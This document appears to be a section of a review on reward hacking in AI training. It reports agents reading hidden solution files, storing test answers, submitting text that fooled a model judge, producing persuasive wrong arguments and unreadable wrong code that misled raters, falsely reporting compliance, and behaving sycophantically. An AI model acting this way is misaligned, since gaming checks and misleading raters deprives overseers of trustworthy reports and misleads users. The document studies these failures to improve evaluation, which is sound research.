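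A defence against memorized answers had a similar problem. The grader altered its public test programs before using them, to catch agents that had stored the expected outputs. One agent's stored answers still matched all 518 altered programs, because the alterations were superficial. The agent scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. After deeper alterations, the stored answers failed on 98.6% of programs.

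Zarov and colleagues also report that in a public set of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, 519 (about a fifth) still had the solution in the project files. Xiaomi's hacking agent may not have screened these tasks, so the finding does not contradict Xiaomi's account. It does show why a second team should inspect environments before reusing them.

Some of the flaws could have been found before training with very little effort. In one environment, a program that reports an error for every input gets 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that empty, constant and do-nothing answers score close to zero. This test requires only the knowledge that such answers are worthless, so it can be run without a reference solution or a trained policy.

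Both reports are developers' own accounts, and neither compares training in audited environments with training in unaudited ones. They provide better evidence that audits before training miss exploits than of how many exploits such audits prevent. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports another case. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to submit text that caused the model judge to accept wrong results. The developers stopped the exploit by adding another check to the judge.

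### Environments with planted exploits

A designer who plants an exploit knows where it is, so software can record every use of it without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* planted exploits in text-based games by hiding files that contained the solution or adding a bug to the rules. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 tasks in which an agent works at a computer terminal. They put the reference solution and the tests in a separate folder and recorded any access to them.

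Five models attempted all 89 tasks under five instructions. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of its runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on reading the folder reduced it to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning and was still 16.3% with the explicit ban.

The figures for runs without a warning need careful interpretation, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. One model opened the tests, used them, and said so in its final report. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* acknowledges that an agent may also open files out of curiosity, so the software can detect that an agent read the files, but not always why.

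These environments measure a policy's tendency to use a known exploit, but they cannot show whether the original tasks contain unknown ones. Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on hacking because a policy that never touches the planted files may be using another flaw. A high rate also provides little information about the original tasks, since the designers added the exploit themselves.

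The tendency to hack also depends on the exploit. Roth and colleagues tested four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, and on EvilGenie, another benchmark of hacking in code. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four on the terminal tasks but the least on ImpossibleBench. A developer therefore can't infer from a policy's response to one planted exploit how it will respond to a different one.

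Developers could also use planted exploits to estimate how much an audit misses. If a developer hides 20 exploits in a set of environments and an auditing agent finds 12, the agent probably misses a good share of real exploits of the same kind.

### Whether weak tests lead to hacking

None of this shows that training on hackable tasks makes a model worse, and observational evidence is hard to interpret. Rajan examined 134 public submissions to SWE-bench and found that their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But the gap was almost the same for tasks Sonnet 5.5 could pass in any way, honestly or not. When he combined three attack runs and adjusted for this, a modest effect of hackability remained.

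Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, directly tested the effect of weak tests, with the main hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. The study used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, a companion project that supplies about 105 further tests per problem. Zhang trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 problems for 400 steps. Five runs received reward for passing the original tests and five for passing the extra tests, with everything else the same.

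The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but made almost no difference to performance on new problems. The models trained on the stronger tests were 0.20 points ahead on those problems when scored with the extra tests. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Two other small models gave similar results.

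The experiment also tested an audit that developers could run before training. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem from the base model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Problems with more of these solutions tended to be those on which training later rewarded more false positives (rank correlation 0.80). This is good evidence that sampling from a base model can locate weak rewards. However, the audit and the later measurement both relied on the extra tests, so errors in those tests could have raised the correlation. When Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the first model, he could verify only 47.6% as wrong code.

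False positives were as common at the start of training as later, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to seek out gaps in the tests. Zhang limits this conclusion to small models, short problems and short runs. The agents in the Avalon-M1 run were much more capable and had hours to explore, and they learned to exploit their environments.

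In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible explanation for such differences. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a reward that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when every problem accepted a different wrong answer and 16% when all the problems accepted the same one.

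A network uses the same parameters for every problem, so when one problem rewards a wrong answer, the update makes that answer more likely on other problems too. Training on problems that reject the answer lowers its probability again. Training on the other 63 problems therefore counteracts an error that only one problem accepts, but nothing counteracts an error that all 64 accept.

The size of these effects depended on the training settings. The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points when all problems accepted the same wrong answer. At the highest learning rates, even errors specific to one problem became more common. Li and colleagues present their explanation of the conflicting studies as a hypothesis, and results from a network this small can't confirm it for language models.

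The hypothesis fits the other evidence. In the largest group of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had little opportunity to reinforce one mistake across problems. Fetching a published solution or giving a constant answer, by contrast, can work on many tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty rewards, lists a mathematics experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed. In that experiment, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, which are the same for every problem.

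If this is right, audits should record how many tasks a given exploit works on, and how often the base policy already produces it across those tasks. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. A rate like Rajan's would not distinguish between the two repairs, because it counts hackable tasks but doesn't measure whether the same behaviour would pass them all.

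## Human evaluation as a stand-in for the true reward

A reference solution exists only where someone has already solved the task. Many requests to a language model, such as those for advice or an explanation, have no agreed correct answer. For these, a careful person's judgement is the closest thing to the true reward. Developers already collect human judgements to train reward models, and they can hold some back from training to check the proxy.

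A developer with 10,000 human comparisons between pairs of replies might train the reward model on 9,000 of them and measure its accuracy on the other 1,000.

### Judgements before and after optimization

Held-out comparisons usually use replies from the base policy, so they are available before optimization but contain little information about rare behaviour. If one base-policy reply in a thousand cites an invented statistic, a set of 1,000 held-out pairs will contain about two such replies. A reward model could badly overrate both and lower its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, yet a policy trained on it might learn to invent statistics all the time.

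A developer who lacks the true reward can ask people to judge the outputs of a trial optimization. Any of the proxy's errors that the policy has learned to exploit will be common in those outputs. If the proxy score rises while the human ratings fall, the proxy is rewarding something that people dislike.

Because the proxy imitates human judgement, optimizing it may teach a policy to win approval without deserving it. Human evaluators then judge outputs that training has selected for their appeal to people, a problem that largely doesn't affect judgements of base-policy replies.

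### What holding out secures

Like reward models in an ensemble, human raters make some errors that are specific to one rater on one occasion and others that they all share. New judgements from the same raters under the same instructions contain different individual errors but the same shared ones. A held-out check therefore reveals *overfitting*, in which a reward model has learned accidents of its training sample, but not a bias that the raters share. A reward model that has learned this bias scores higher on the check.

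For example, suppose the longer of two replies is truly better half of the time. Raters always choose it when it is better, and they also choose it 60% of the time when it is worse. A proxy that only counts words agrees with the raters on 80% of held-out comparisons, while the true reward agrees on only 70%. Collecting more comparisons makes both estimates more precise, but the proxy still agrees with the raters more often.

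Real raters have biases of this kind. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analyzed human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing against models of these preferences sometimes made replies more agreeable and less truthful. A second group of raters with different instructions can expose biases caused by the first instructions, but not biases that most people share.

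A held-out set also becomes less independent as a developer uses it to choose or adjust a reward. Suppose a developer compares 20 reward models on the same 500 held-out comparisons, and each would agree with the raters 70% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 74% by luck alone, but would score about 70% on fresh comparisons. A developer who reads the failures and adjusts the reward to fix them is in effect training on the held-out set. Judgements from a trial run also lose their independence if the developer retrains the reward model on the judged outputs. One remedy is to reserve a final set of judgements and use it only once, after choosing the reward.

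### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI replies and chose the better one in each pair. A second page then showed the chosen reply and asked them to justify their choice. In four trials per person, this page showed the rejected reply instead. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant praised the substituted reply for its "specific and accurate information", although that reply described Lucifer as a planet.

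This result shows that written justifications are a poor check on labels, because people readily justified choices they had not made. The 91% is not a rate of wrong labels, since the participants made their choices before the swap and an ordinary labelling platform does not swap them. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is more direct evidence that labels are unstable.

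Random errors in the held-out labels also make proxies harder to distinguish. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the true reward itself would score 75% and a proxy that is right about 90% of pairs would score about 70%, which shrinks the difference from 10 points to 5.

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect the proxy by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some of the training data. With 10% of the pairs swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average score difference between the better and worse replies was more sensitive. For a small reward model, it halved when about 16% of the pairs were swapped, and for a larger one, when about 33% were.

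It also mattered which pairs were swapped. Swapping the 30% with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, but swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. People probably make most of their errors on close pairs, so experiments that flip pairs at random may understate how much human error weakens the signal.

Wu then used the damaged reward models to select the best of up to 64 replies, with the undamaged one as the gold model. As the share of swapped pairs grew, the benefit of selection shrank, and it disappeared at 50%. The proxy scores kept rising with the number of replies, as any proxy's would, because a larger set tends to have a higher maximum. At 50%, accuracy also fell to chance, so a held-out check would have caught the worst case, but moderate cases are harder to notice.

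### Optimized outputs that mislead raters

The best-known experiment on human judgements of optimized outputs is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the practice of training a policy on a reward that imitates human judgements. The study used two tasks with known answers:

- In *reading comprehension*, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
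- In *programming*, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

The raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

For reading, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model learned from human verdicts on similar arguments, and another on a reward model learned from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the proxy was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the raters, who had written about 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The proxy's results had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between raters.

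Raters approved more outputs after training, although correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
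| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A developer who relied on these approval rates would have concluded that all three policies had improved. In the first row, the raters' judgments were less accurate than chance.

Lack of effort does not explain the change, since the reading raters used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds rather than 540). Training made invented evidence more convincing, and arguments for wrong answers stopped contradicting themselves. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all three to five of a rater's tests, whereas the original policy's wrong programs typically failed the first one. Policies trained on the correct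 answers instead of a proxy were correct more often, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often.

### A dispute over the cause

Wen, Zhong and colleagues present this as an unintended result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward models were given the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The code also cut the policy's passages so short that GPT-4o rated 86–88% of questions unanswerable from what remained. Training under these conditions can teach a policy to sound right, but rarely to answer correctly.

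Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the proxy reward. They then removed the passages from the reward model and shortened them for the policy again, but kept the other changes. The policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. This conflicts with their claim that the missing text was the entire cause of the reward hacking, because the hacking did not return when text was missing again. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered, but they did not test these separately.

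For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun this task. The original study's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately not given the passage, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information.

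The criticism makes the experiment poor evidence that well-designed training produces misleading outputs, let alone of how often it does. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and nothing they found changes how the raters responded to the outputs they saw. Optimized outputs did mislead people who were trying to judge correctly. Anyone who listed the reward model's inputs before training would also have noticed the cause, which was that the passage was missing.

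*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related experiment in which ratings diverged from quality. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's replies after RLHF, a large increase. In a set of shopping scenarios, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

### Judging how an agent worked

Raters face a different problem when the true reward depends on how an agent did its work, because the agent's text may not reveal this. For example, an agent asked to open fifty files one at a time may promise to do so, process them all with a single command and report that it has finished. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked volunteers to sort 29 matched pairs of sessions into genuine, partial and false compliance from the agent's text alone. The main analysis covers nine raters and excludes a tenth who had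 information about the agents' commands.

The agent had followed the instruction in 15 of the 29 items, but the majority of the nine raters recognized none of them. The raters also agreed little with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Getting zero out of 15 right is worse than guessing. Random choices among the three categories would have been right about five times on average, with about a 1 in 440 chance of getting none right. The raters probably shared a mistaken idea of what compliance looks like in text, which more raters of the same kind would not have corrected.

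Shin also offers a theorem that no reader, human or machine, can detect the difference from text. The proof assumes that whatever the text does not predict about the agent's behaviour is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Text often contains clues, such as a detail that appears in only one file. In preliminary results, six language models judging the same items were right 40–53% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. A weaker claim holds without the independence assumption, namely that nobody can distinguish an honest session from a dishonest one by reading if both produce the same text.

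Logging the agent's commands solves most of this problem. Automatic scoring from the logs was at least 95% accurate, though it only had to sort sessions into two categories, which is an easier task. Accuracy was also high because the study defines compliance by which commands the agent ran, and the log records those commands. A log would not show whether the agent properly used the files it opened, so the study planted errors in the files and counted how many the agent found.

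### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

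OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, including those that test behaviour. An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that they liked it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

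OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, were less positive. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style. None of this testing explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation for it in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

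The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

The A/B test used fresh judgements of the optimized model's outputs, so it was "held out" in the usual sense. But it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new reward, so the update would probably have done well in the test whether it made the model more helpful or merely more flattering. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, not just by what they enjoyed.

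OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing count for more in the final decision.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some releases will have an earlier trial phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback.

A single failure can't show how much weight expert unease deserves. The account doesn't include how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that acted on every vague concern would also reject good updates. Still, when experts disagree with user ratings that are also part of the reward, that is a reason to investigate before release.

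### More time, better tools and easier checks

Human judgement is more reliable when people have enough time and cannot be influenced by the policy's output. In the reading task, the correct answers also came from people, but three to five of them had answered each question without a time limit and without seeing the policy's argument. A developer can copy this by asking experts to answer a sample of tasks before they read any outputs, much as decoupled feedback collects judgements where the agent cannot influence them. This works only for tasks whose answers experts can settle in advance. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also did not vary the time limit, so their results don't show whether people with unlimited time would resist the arguments if they read them.

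How much a tool helps raters depends on how well they use it. The programming raters could run every program, but after training they still accepted almost half of the wrong ones. The benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem, which caught the programs that had passed a rater's three to five simple tests. Giving raters the full set would have removed these errors but also made their verdicts almost unnecessary.

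Some tasks are easier to check than to do. A person who can't write a sorting program can still see whether a list is in order. In the reading task, a rater with no time to read the passage could use a text search to catch an invented quotation, but not a genuine one taken out of context. The trained policies used both. Personal advice may have no quick check, since its effects can take weeks to appear. In its first statement about GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to how their use of the chatbot changes over time.

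Language models can also help raters by criticizing an output, debating its merits, writing tests or dividing a task into smaller parts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues list these methods but did not try them. They note that most earlier studies of such help did not test it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter after optimization.

One test tried a *probe*, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its output is wrong. On a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, the probe scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On policies that had learned to mislead raters through RLHF, it did little better than guessing.

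An *auditing game* tests how well experts detect hidden flaws. In one, four human teams investigated a model that its developers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model so that others can test auditing methods. As with exploits planted in coding environments, the developer knows what the flaw is and can measure what the auditors miss. But the probe's failure shows that a method can work almost perfectly on a planted flaw and fail on one that arose in training.

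These studies largely do not measure how much expertise helps. Shin used non-experts and acknowledges that experts might do better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues recruited people with relevant experience but did not compare them with more or less capable raters. They also warn that developers who read a few outputs to check on progress are human raters too, and the same outputs may mislead them.
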